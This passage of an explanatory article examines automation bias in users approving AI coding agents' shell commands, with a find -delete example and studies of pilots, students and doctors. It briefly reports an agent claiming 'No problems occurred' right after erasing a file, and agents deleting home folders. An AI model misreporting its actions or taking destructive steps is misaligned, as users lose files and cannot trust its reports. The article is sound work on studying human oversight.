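# Automation bias and over-trust in AI-generated commands: why users accept outputs they do not understand

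## What a permission prompt asks of a user, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and to make errors as a result. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, largely in studies of the computer aids that warn and advise pilots. AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks by themselves, have since brought a similar problem to a much wider group of people. Before a risky step, an agent often stops and asks the user for permission. The step is usually a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to do something immediately, such as delete, copy or send files. Many users approve these commands without reading them, or without being able to read them, and there is more than one plausible reason why.

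### How a command reaches the user

GitHub's help page for its Copilot agent, *Allowing and denying tool use*, states that a shell command "can do anything your user account can do", including installing packages, deleting files and making network requests.

The AI model inside an agent cannot run a command directly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The user opens a session in a project folder and types a request, which a program around the model, the harness, passes on. The model responds with text in a fixed format that names a tool and its input, such as the shell and a command to run in it. The harness either carries out this action or first shows a permission prompt, a message that displays the action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. The harness then returns the result to the model, which produces the next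 action. One session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

Rules in the harness determine whether a prompt appears, and many of them simply match the text of the command. Anthropic lists the file-search program `find` among the commands that its agent Claude Code runs without asking, since searching changes nothing. Adding `-delete` to the command triggers a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode. Anthropic's sample prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), a note that it requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, yes without further prompts for commands that begin the same way, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's prompt similarly lets the user approve once or for the rest of the session.

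*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 comparison of approval designs, found that most permission prompts in real products consist of the raw command on a single line. A few show only "Allow this action?", and the paper describes the users of those prompts as essentially guessing.

Coding agents no longer always rely on a human reviewer. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made "auto mode" the normal starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions. In this mode, a second AI model reviews actions and the user sees few prompts. Manual mode remains available. In May 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent still sent approval prompts to the user by default.

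### One command in two orders

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and a prompt appears with the description "Delete old logs" above this line:

`find . -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

Log files are the running records that programs keep of their own activity. The line matches its description, and a reader can check each part of it in *find(1)*, the manual page for GNU find.

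The word `find` starts the program, and the dot tells it to search the current folder and everything inside it. The rest is an expression that `find` evaluates from left to right for each file. `-name "*.log"` is a test, true for names that end in ".log". The asterisk stands for any text, and the quotation marks stop the shell from replacing the pattern with actual file names before `find` receives it. `-mtime +30` is a second test, true for files last changed at least 31 full days ago, because `find` counts age in whole 24-hour periods, drops any fraction and requires more than 30. `-delete` is an action that removes each file that passes both tests.

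No word joins these pieces, so `find` treats them as joined by "and". If one is false for a file, `find` skips the rest and moves on to the next file. A photograph fails the name test, so `find` never reaches `-delete`. Yesterday's log passes the name test but fails the age test. Only an old log passes both and is deleted.

Now the same pieces with `-delete` in front:

`find . -delete -name "*.log" -mtime +30`

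`find` now runs the deletion first, so it deletes the photograph. The deletion counts as "true", so `find` goes on to check whether the deleted file's name ends in ".log", but the result has no effect. `-delete` also makes `find` process each folder's contents before the folder itself, so it deletes the folders too once they are empty. It turns off the list of matching files that `find` would otherwise print, so a successful run prints nothing. `find` does reorder some tests for speed, but only in ways that preserve the overall effect, so the photograph is still deleted. The manual page warns that putting `-delete` first makes `find` try to delete everything below the starting point, and the longer GNU manual suggests a trial run with `-print`, which only lists files, before the real one.

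"Delete old logs" seems to fit both lines. They contain the same seven pieces, and a user who checks that the line mentions logs, thirty days and deletion will find all three in either one. The description is even true of the second line, which deletes the old logs along with everything else.

People make this mistake without AI too. In 2022 a user wrote to the program's bug list, baffled that a command with `-delete` before `-name` had wiped the whole folder. Berny (2022), a maintainer, explained that the correct order first filters by name and then deletes what remains. A reader can't learn this rule from the command itself. In *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, Youngman (2022), another maintainer, pointed to the warning in the documentation and could think of little else to do, short of making people pass a quiz before their first use.

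Sometimes knowing the rules is not enough either. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, an ordinary command that compiles a program, in a project that contains a malicious component. The build reads the user's secret login key, but the prompt shows only `cargo build`. In one of the 290 public reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~). The shell treats an unprotected tilde as shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. Public reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people mostly write up disasters, but they do give an idea of how serious it can be. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired.

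So a user has to judge two things when answering a prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes them as the consequences of the operation and its fit with the task the developer delegated. In the log example, the user has to know how `find` reads its arguments and whether anybody still needs logs from two months ago. Even an expert on shell commands may not know the second.

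### The vocabulary of automation errors

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. They make a commission error when they follow the aid even though other available information shows that it is wrong.

Approving the second `find` line on the basis of "Delete old logs" is a commission error, at least for someone who knows the rule about order, because the contrary evidence was on the screen. The term fits a beginner less well, because Skitka's participants knew how to read their gauges and a beginner can't read the command. With `cargo build`, there is no contrary evidence on the screen, so mistakenly approving it is a different kind of error. Omission errors are easiest to see just after the prompt. One agent in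 the collection from Zhong and colleagues reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, and a user who therefore didn't check the folder would have made one. At the prompt itself, the equivalent is to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

Complacency is watching a usually reliable automated system too little to notice when it fails. At a permission prompt, a complacent user might approve two hundred harmless commands in an afternoon and barely look at the next one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, and concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. A developer who could explain the `find` example to a colleague might still approve the wrong version.

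Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described a related problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". When a machine takes over most of a job, the operator is left with the difficult tasks and the tiring duty of monitoring, but loses the daily practice that both require. Someone who leaves every shell command to an agent gets little practice in reading them.

Trust, the belief that a system's output is good, is also distinct from reliance, which is acting on that output. Over-trust is trust higher than the system's actual reliability on the task warrants. People can follow a faulty system without over-trusting it, as Skitka's participants did when they underrated their aid and still followed many of its wrong directives. Likewise, a user can think an agent sloppy and still approve its command because a deadline is an hour away. The reverse also happens, when someone who thinks highly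 of an agent reads every line because the computer it is working on holds customer data.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Measuring how well people review commands takes two counts. A miss is a dangerous action that the user approves. A false alarm is a safe action that the user refuses. Either count is easy to bring down to zero by itself, since a person who refuses everything never misses and a person who approves everything never raises a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines them to capture how well someone tells dangerous from safe, apart from any general leaning toward yes or no:

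d′ = z(share of dangerous actions refused) − z(share of safe actions refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about +1 and 16% about −1.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each review 100 dangerous and 100 safe commands. Ana refuses 80 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the safe ones, so her d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Ben refuses 50 and 2, so his d′ is 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05. They are almost equally good at telling the two kinds apart, but Ben lets through 50 dangerous commands and Ana 20, because he is more inclined to approve commands. Someone who refuses 10 of each has a d′ of zero and would do as well by refusing commands at random. The measure assumes bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of command, and it has no finite value when someone refuses all or none of one kind.

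Real usage logs rarely allow this calculation, because nobody has labelled which commands were dangerous. They do give an approval rate, but a very high one doesn't prove carelessness. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and somebody who approves everything without reading approves 100%. At 97%, the rate in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user refuses 30 prompts in 1,000, but the rate doesn't show whether the dangerous command was among them. Measuring vigilance requires knowing what people do with the dangerous commands specifically, which in practice mostly means planting some.

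### Three reasons for the same yes

Even when a user has definitely missed an error, the cause can be unclear. A user who approved the `find` line with `-delete` in front may not have looked at it, because it was the fortieth prompt of the day and they approved it before reading. In that case, anything that regains the user's attention should help, whether a pause, a change in the prompt's appearance or fewer prompts.

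Alternatively, the user may have read the whole line, compared it with "Delete old logs" and found nothing wrong because they could not judge the command. More time and sterner warnings would probably do little here, since the user lacks either knowledge of the rule or, as with `cargo build`, information that the prompt never contained.

The remaining possibility is that the user reasonably decided not to read the command. Reading takes time, most commands are harmless, and the folder may have a backup from this morning. A bad outcome does not by itself make that a bad decision. If the decision was reasonable, the same user should start reading when the stakes go up.

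## Flight simulator experiments on why people follow a wrong computer

An experimenter can tell these three reasons apart only with a task in which the person could certainly have caught the error. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center built one in the 1990s using a simple flight simulator. The simulator's computer aid sometimes made mistakes, but its instruments were always right, and the students who used it knew this.

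### An aid that failed on twelve events in a hundred

In the first study that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The task that needed the most constant attention was using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds if the student didn't react, so looking away for too long meant missing the event. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

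Half of the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The others also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel in the corner of the screen that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. For six of the 100 events, the aid displayed no message. For another six, it displayed a wrong directive, which students could have caught with a glance at the map or gauges.

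Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it displayed nothing, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Of the 39 students in that analysis, one followed none and 23% followed all six.

Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, which does not fit these means. The group missed 2.44 of the 6 events, or 41%, so its accuracy was 59%. The published version agrees with the means, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news story about the journal article that lists 41% missed with the aid and 3% without it. The 65% is probably the share of wrong directives that students followed (3.92 of 6), copied into the wrong sentence.

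Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better. The totals break down like this, with the last column's "about 6" found by subtracting the other entries from the total:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid displayed nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
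| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The unaided students look oddly weak on the 88 routine events. On the six unannounced ones any button press counted as noticing, whereas a routine event needed the right button, which probably explains most of the gap.)

So users with the aid handled about 11 more routine events correctly and about 6 fewer of the twelve failures. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) summarized the experiment by saying that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the twelve failures but false of the total. The total counts every error equally, so which summary is fairer depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If an error on one of the twelve failures were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a routine error, the aid would do more harm than good.

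On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were right, when the true figure was 94%, but they still obeyed most of the wrong ones. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66.

Skitka also writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. This looks like a misreading, because according to the labels in her table of correlations, the students had estimated how often the aid failed, and these estimates correlated negatively with errors. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, as one would expect. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own behavior to themselves.

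### A co-pilot, an order and a label

Skitka's second study tested ways to make people check the aid's directives. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In a pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Crews received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they *could* check the directives against the instruments, and some that they *must*. The rest were told to check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

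On average, crews made 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors out of six. Skitka found no effect of the co-pilot or the "Verify" label. Crews ordered to check made 3.31 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for crews given the ordinary instructions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Only teaching people about the two kinds of error clearly helped. Crews with that training made 2.59 commission errors, but as many omission errors as the other crews. Skitka reported the same pattern in the journal version of the study.

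The label's failure is the result most obviously relevant to permission prompts. It probably failed because "Verify" appeared on right and wrong directives alike, so it could remind people to check without indicating when they needed to. The study split 96 crews across twelve combinations of conditions, eight to each, so a small benefit might have gone undetected, though a large one would have shown up.

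The training result is encouraging but modest, because crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives (2.59 out of 6). It makes sense that the training did not reduce omission errors, since in those cases no directive appeared on the screen to remind crews of what they had learned. Researchers have since tried training with physicians too, as the next section describes.

Skitka had expected that a co-pilot might either make the pilot more attentive or tempt both to slack off, since people often put in less effort in a group. In an interview with Aviation Today, she suggested that people also treat a computer as a team member and share responsibility with it. The students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, which fits this idea. The pairs are weaker evidence, because only the pilot could act and the co-pilot had arithmetic to do.

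Professional pilots behaved similarly to students, which matters because students in a laboratory lose nothing when they press the wrong button. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots who flew computerized cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the team found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experienced pilots were also more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026).

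Aviation Today described an experiment in which pilots flew simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the main alert display showed a false engine fire warning, and nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that this display alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

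These pilots knew the rule and had the evidence, yet acted against both. Their stated trust in the display was about right, but they did not use the display accordingly. Asking people whether they would check a computer's output is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

### Do people overlook the gauges or discount them?

A person who makes a commission error may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. Skitka thought the difference mattered for remedies, because a better display can help someone who didn't look, but someone who sees the evidence and dismisses it is much harder to help.

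To separate the two, she used a written scenario, which removed the need to look at the instruments. Seventy students imagined piloting a twin-engine aircraft in which they hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times. Before each choice, they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were (90%, 80% or 50% for each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

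Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. If people discounted the gauges, the average should have been above zero, but it was only 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had acted before consulting the gauges, rather than weighing the gauges and rejecting them.

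In the aircraft data, few students scored zero, and most scored around −0.33 or +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But almost entirely sensible choices would produce the same scores. Of the 18 choices, six favored the computer on reliability, six favored the gauges and six were ties. Someone who always followed the more reliable source and gave every tie to the computer would score (6 + 6 − 6) / 18 = +0.33. Giving every tie to the gauges would produce −0.33. If the students did this, their preference affected only the ties, where it did no harm.

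The scenarios are good evidence that people are not simply in awe of computers. But they leave out nearly everything that made the simulator difficult, including the joystick, the 10-second window and the need to look at the gauges, and they include exact reliability figures, which people rarely have. The simulator students arguably had even better information, since the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right. That makes it harder to believe that they saw a gauge contradict the computer and dismissed it, but it does not show what they did instead.

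The car and reactor scenarios showed a different bias, toward whichever source recommended action. In these scenarios, one source recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, and the other implied that nothing needed doing. In the reactor scenario, the average response favored the computer (+0.36) when the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges (−0.38) when the gauges did. In the car scenario, people showed this bias when the driver was in a safe neighborhood, but not when pulling over meant stopping in a dangerous one.

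This complicates the simulator result. The aid's wrong directives in the simulator nearly always recommended pressing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or pressing something else. Some of the 3.92 may therefore reflect a readiness to act rather than belief in the computer, as Skitka acknowledged. A coding agent's permission prompt is similar, because it always proposes an action and the alternative is to do nothing. Going by the car scenario, users would lose their readiness to act only if they saw a danger in the command.

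### Looking without seeing

Skitka's simulator did not record where people looked, but an experiment in Berlin logged exactly which readings they opened. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. The student then had to find the cause and send the right repair order. Each reading needed for this stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then showed for 10 seconds.

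Fourteen students did the work unaided, and 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. Depending on the version, the aid stopped at the diagnosis, added a list of steps, or carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. All the students had trained for most of a day and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters had explicitly warned the aided students to check each diagnosis before acting on it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis.

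Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The number who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions of the aid.

Surprisingly, the logs showed that only seven of the 18 had skipped a reading they needed. The other eleven had opened every one, so the contradiction had been on their screens. The students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if they had noticed something wrong, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace.

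Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had kept checking the readings without taking them in, and ran a second experiment to test this. In it, 88 students used the aid that carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other.

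Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the information they needed. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow on their screens had been much lower. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and this student could give no clear reason for following it. Manzey and colleagues therefore distinguish three routes to a commission error: checking incompletely, discounting the contrary evidence, and looking at the evidence without taking it in.

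The numbers are small, and the label "looking without seeing" is based on four people. They could in principle have briefly noticed something that the diagnosis then replaced in their memory. Some evidence against this is that 73 of the 77 students who caught the error remembered all of their readings correctly. Across the two experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the evidence.

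The Berlin results agree with Skitka's scenarios on discounting, which accounted for one of the eleven Berlin cases when the experimenters asked. But putting evidence in front of people is a weaker remedy than she had hoped. The students in her scenarios had to pass a short test on what the computer and the gauges were recommending before they could begin, so they had certainly taken the evidence in. People who open a reading or have a command on the screen may not take it in.

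### Attention and experience

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain most of this through attention. People have limited attention, so when a manual task competes with an automated one, they attend less to the one that seems to run without them. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs specifically under this kind of load and that simple practice does not prevent it.

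Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit could build up. Each correct diagnosis adds a little trust and makes checking feel less necessary, so the person checks less. When nothing bad happens, the lighter checking is reinforced. A failure lowers trust much more than a correct diagnosis raises it.

They tested this in the second experiment by letting half of the students see the aid fail at the start. When it failed again at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure sharply lowered trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to largely recover. These students still checked carefully throughout, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. This is another case in which trust and reliance did not change together.

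The idea that complacency builds up gradually got less support. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses before the failure were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. Complacency may set in very quickly, or the experiment may have been too short to show a gradual build-up. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in working life, while their experiment lasted only hours.

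Some of the reduced checking was reasonable. In the first Berlin experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They kept opening about 93% of the essential ones, and their diagnoses did not suffer. However, for the hardest faults, students whose aid did everything once they confirmed tended to skip an important extra test that would have told two similar faults apart. Students using the other versions of the aid, who still had to carry out repairs themselves, skipped this test less often. A coding agent that needs only the user's approval to run a command most resembles the aid that did everything.

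Competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review of studies, many of them medical, in which automation bias appeared even when people had only one task. Advice may also affect the judgment itself. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* modeled 24 people who each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, sometimes with an aid that was right 90% of the time. In the model, the aid's advice suppresses the answer that conflicts with it, so a person looking at the right evidence can still need more of it than usual before going against the computer.

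### When the user cannot read the gauge

For a user who knows the `find` program, the command shown under "Delete old logs" is the equivalent of the gauge in these experiments. The user may answer before reading it, or may look at it and see the words they expected. The Berlin evidence suggests that the second mistake is not rare, and neither an instruction to check nor a fixed label seems to help much. Existing prompts already include something close to the "Verify" label, such as Claude Code's note that a command requires approval.

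Unlike a beginner, the students in both laboratories had trained on their instruments and could read them unaided. The group without the aid noticed 97% of the critical events in one experiment and made 13 correct diagnoses out of 14 in the other, so the researchers could blame the aid for the errors of the students who used it. There is no reason to expect a beginner to do nearly as well with the `find` command if the description were removed. The beginner's mistake might look identical to a student's in a log of approvals, but the aid would not have drawn the beginner away from a judgment they could otherwise have made.

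Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and designers at Delft University of Technology, argue that a person shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible. They call the bias weak when the person does not consult the evidence, and strong when the person is aware of it but follows the computer anyway. They count evidence as accessible if the person, with the expertise appropriate to their role, could have recognized the contradiction by making their best effort. Information that is technically available but unreasonably hard to get does not count.

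By this test, a system administrator who approves the version with `-delete` in front is biased, and a beginner probably isn't. But "appropriate to their role" is hard to apply here. A pilot's license establishes what a pilot should be able to read, but there is no such standard for people who use coding agents, who range from administrators to somebody making a website for a relative. It is also unclear how much effort users should have to spend on getting the evidence. A student in the simulator needed only to glance at the gauge. Anyone can read the rule about `-delete` in the manual, but a beginner would have to find the right page, understand it and apply it to the line in the prompt. That might be reasonable for one command, but doing it for every prompt in a long session would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

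This affects which remedies could work. The training that reduced commission errors in Skitka's study gave people a reason to check instruments they already understood. The same training could make beginners suspicious, but if they can't read a command, suspicion can only make them refuse more commands, including harmless ones. Misses would fall and false alarms would rise, but d′, their ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, would stay about the same.

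Even an expert approving `cargo build` has nothing like the simulator's gauges to check the command against. The closest simulator condition would be an aid that gave wrong directives to a student with no map or gauges. Neither Skitka nor Manzey ran that condition, since it would have measured only how often people guess. Some newer approval screens try to provide a check by showing more evidence about what a command will do.

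## Doctors given wrong advice by a computer

Most people who take advice from a computer at work fall somewhere between the students in the simulator, who could read their instruments, and a beginner who cannot read a `find` command. The best evidence on them comes from medicine, where researchers have given wrong advice to students, junior doctors and specialists with 15 years of practice.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

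In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean a harmless finding, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. The category helps decide whether a woman goes home, comes back for another scan or has a biopsy.

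The experimenters prepared the suggestions themselves, without an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
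| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They still got more than half of the twelve wrong.

The third column shows how these radiologists did when the suggestions were correct. Nobody in the study read the mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how well they would have done alone. Some of the drop therefore comes from losing good help, but it is impossible to tell from this study how much.

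The figures allow a rough estimate of d′, a measure of how well the readers told good suggestions from bad ones. A radiologist who rates a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion has refused a bad suggestion, and one who rates it wrongly despite a correct suggestion has refused a good one. The very experienced readers refused at least 45.5% of the bad suggestions and 17.7% of the good ones, for a d′ of about 0.8. The inexperienced readers refused at least 19.8% of the bad ones and 20.3% of the good ones, for a d′ of about zero. The true values could be higher, because a reader may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category. On this estimate, the inexperienced readers went against the computer about as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

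Copying every suggestion from the computer would have given a score of 70% on the 40 mammograms. According to the table, the inexperienced readers scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced readers would therefore have done better by relying on the computer completely, and the very experienced readers did only slightly better than that. However, the score treats all errors as equally serious, which a hospital would not do.

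In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the study's AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. Sánchez seems right to conclude that the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

Dratsch suggested several safeguards in the press release, including showing how confident the system is and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. However, holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors.

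### Experience helps more against false alarms than against silence

Experience seems to protect people unevenly. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the computer when it suggested a category that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers who looked for bulges in blood vessels on brain scans. Among scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without it.

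The strongest evidence that training helps comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was sometimes badly wrong. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in years four and five, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well in both situations, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 out of 5, against 3 for the junior residents.

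Surprisingly, a few years of training protected people better here than 15 years of practice did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. A likely reason is that the cases were written reports, so the residents did not have to spot anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. When the findings are in plain words and clearly contradict the advice, knowing what the findings mean may be enough to reject the advice.

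Experts did much worse when the computer failed to flag a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening program, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But the readers cleared more of the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, 39% instead of 21%.

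These readers resisted the tool's commission errors but adopted its omission errors. Eye tracking offers a partial explanation. On the cancers the tool missed, readers' eyes stopped slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, a trade report on the study, Taib attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% change in eye movements looks small next to a loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, much as the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. The study cannot establish whether they did, and its cases deliberately included many AI errors, 28 in 60.

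### A drug reference one click away

Radiologists have only the image to check against. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested people who could look up the answer. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each used a simulated program to order medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient came with a list of medicines to prescribe, including one that was dangerous for that patient and that the student was supposed to leave out.

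For three patients the program gave no alerts, and for three its alerts were right. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine but did give one about a safe medicine. The experimenters had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the program's built-in drug reference and follow it if it disagreed with an alert.

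| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | Left out a safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Right | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts also have a striking benefit. The program reduces errors overall if its alerts are right for more than about two in three patients, assuming that both kinds of error count equally and that students behave the same however often the alerts fail. Real alert systems may or may not meet that standard. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model used at hundreds of American hospitals that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

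Without alerts, the medical students missed about half of the dangerous medicines (first row), whereas unaided students in Skitka's flight simulator missed 3% of events. Many of the medical students would therefore have made the wrong judgment even without a wrong alert.

Lyell and colleagues also tried to make the work harder. Some cases had 17 pieces of information and eight medicines, compared with six pieces of information and three medicines in the simple cases. In others, the program interrupted the student with a dose calculation that required holding three figures in memory. Neither change made a clear difference. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of simple cases, 79.3% of cases with an interruption and 75.0% of complex cases.

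This is only weak evidence against the view that automation bias comes from overloaded attention. Students without alerts did about as badly on the simple patients (45.8% missed) as on the complex ones (48.3%), so the extra information probably did not make the task much harder. The half-finished order also stayed on the screen after an interruption, reminding students where they had been.

The interruptions appeared only while a student was viewing the drug reference, so they also show who had opened it, a point Lyell and colleagues do not discuss. When the alerts were wrong, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption. Of those 116, 69 still left out the safe medicine and 92 still missed the dangerous one. Some may have looked up a different medicine or only glanced at the entry. But the false alert linked directly to the entry for the medicine in question, and students who overrode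 false alerts commonly said that the reference listed no such problem. Many of the others seem to have opened the correct source but been unable to use it to overrule the computer.

### Twenty hours of training and a traffic light

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training in AI protects doctors from wrong advice when medical knowledge is not enough. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

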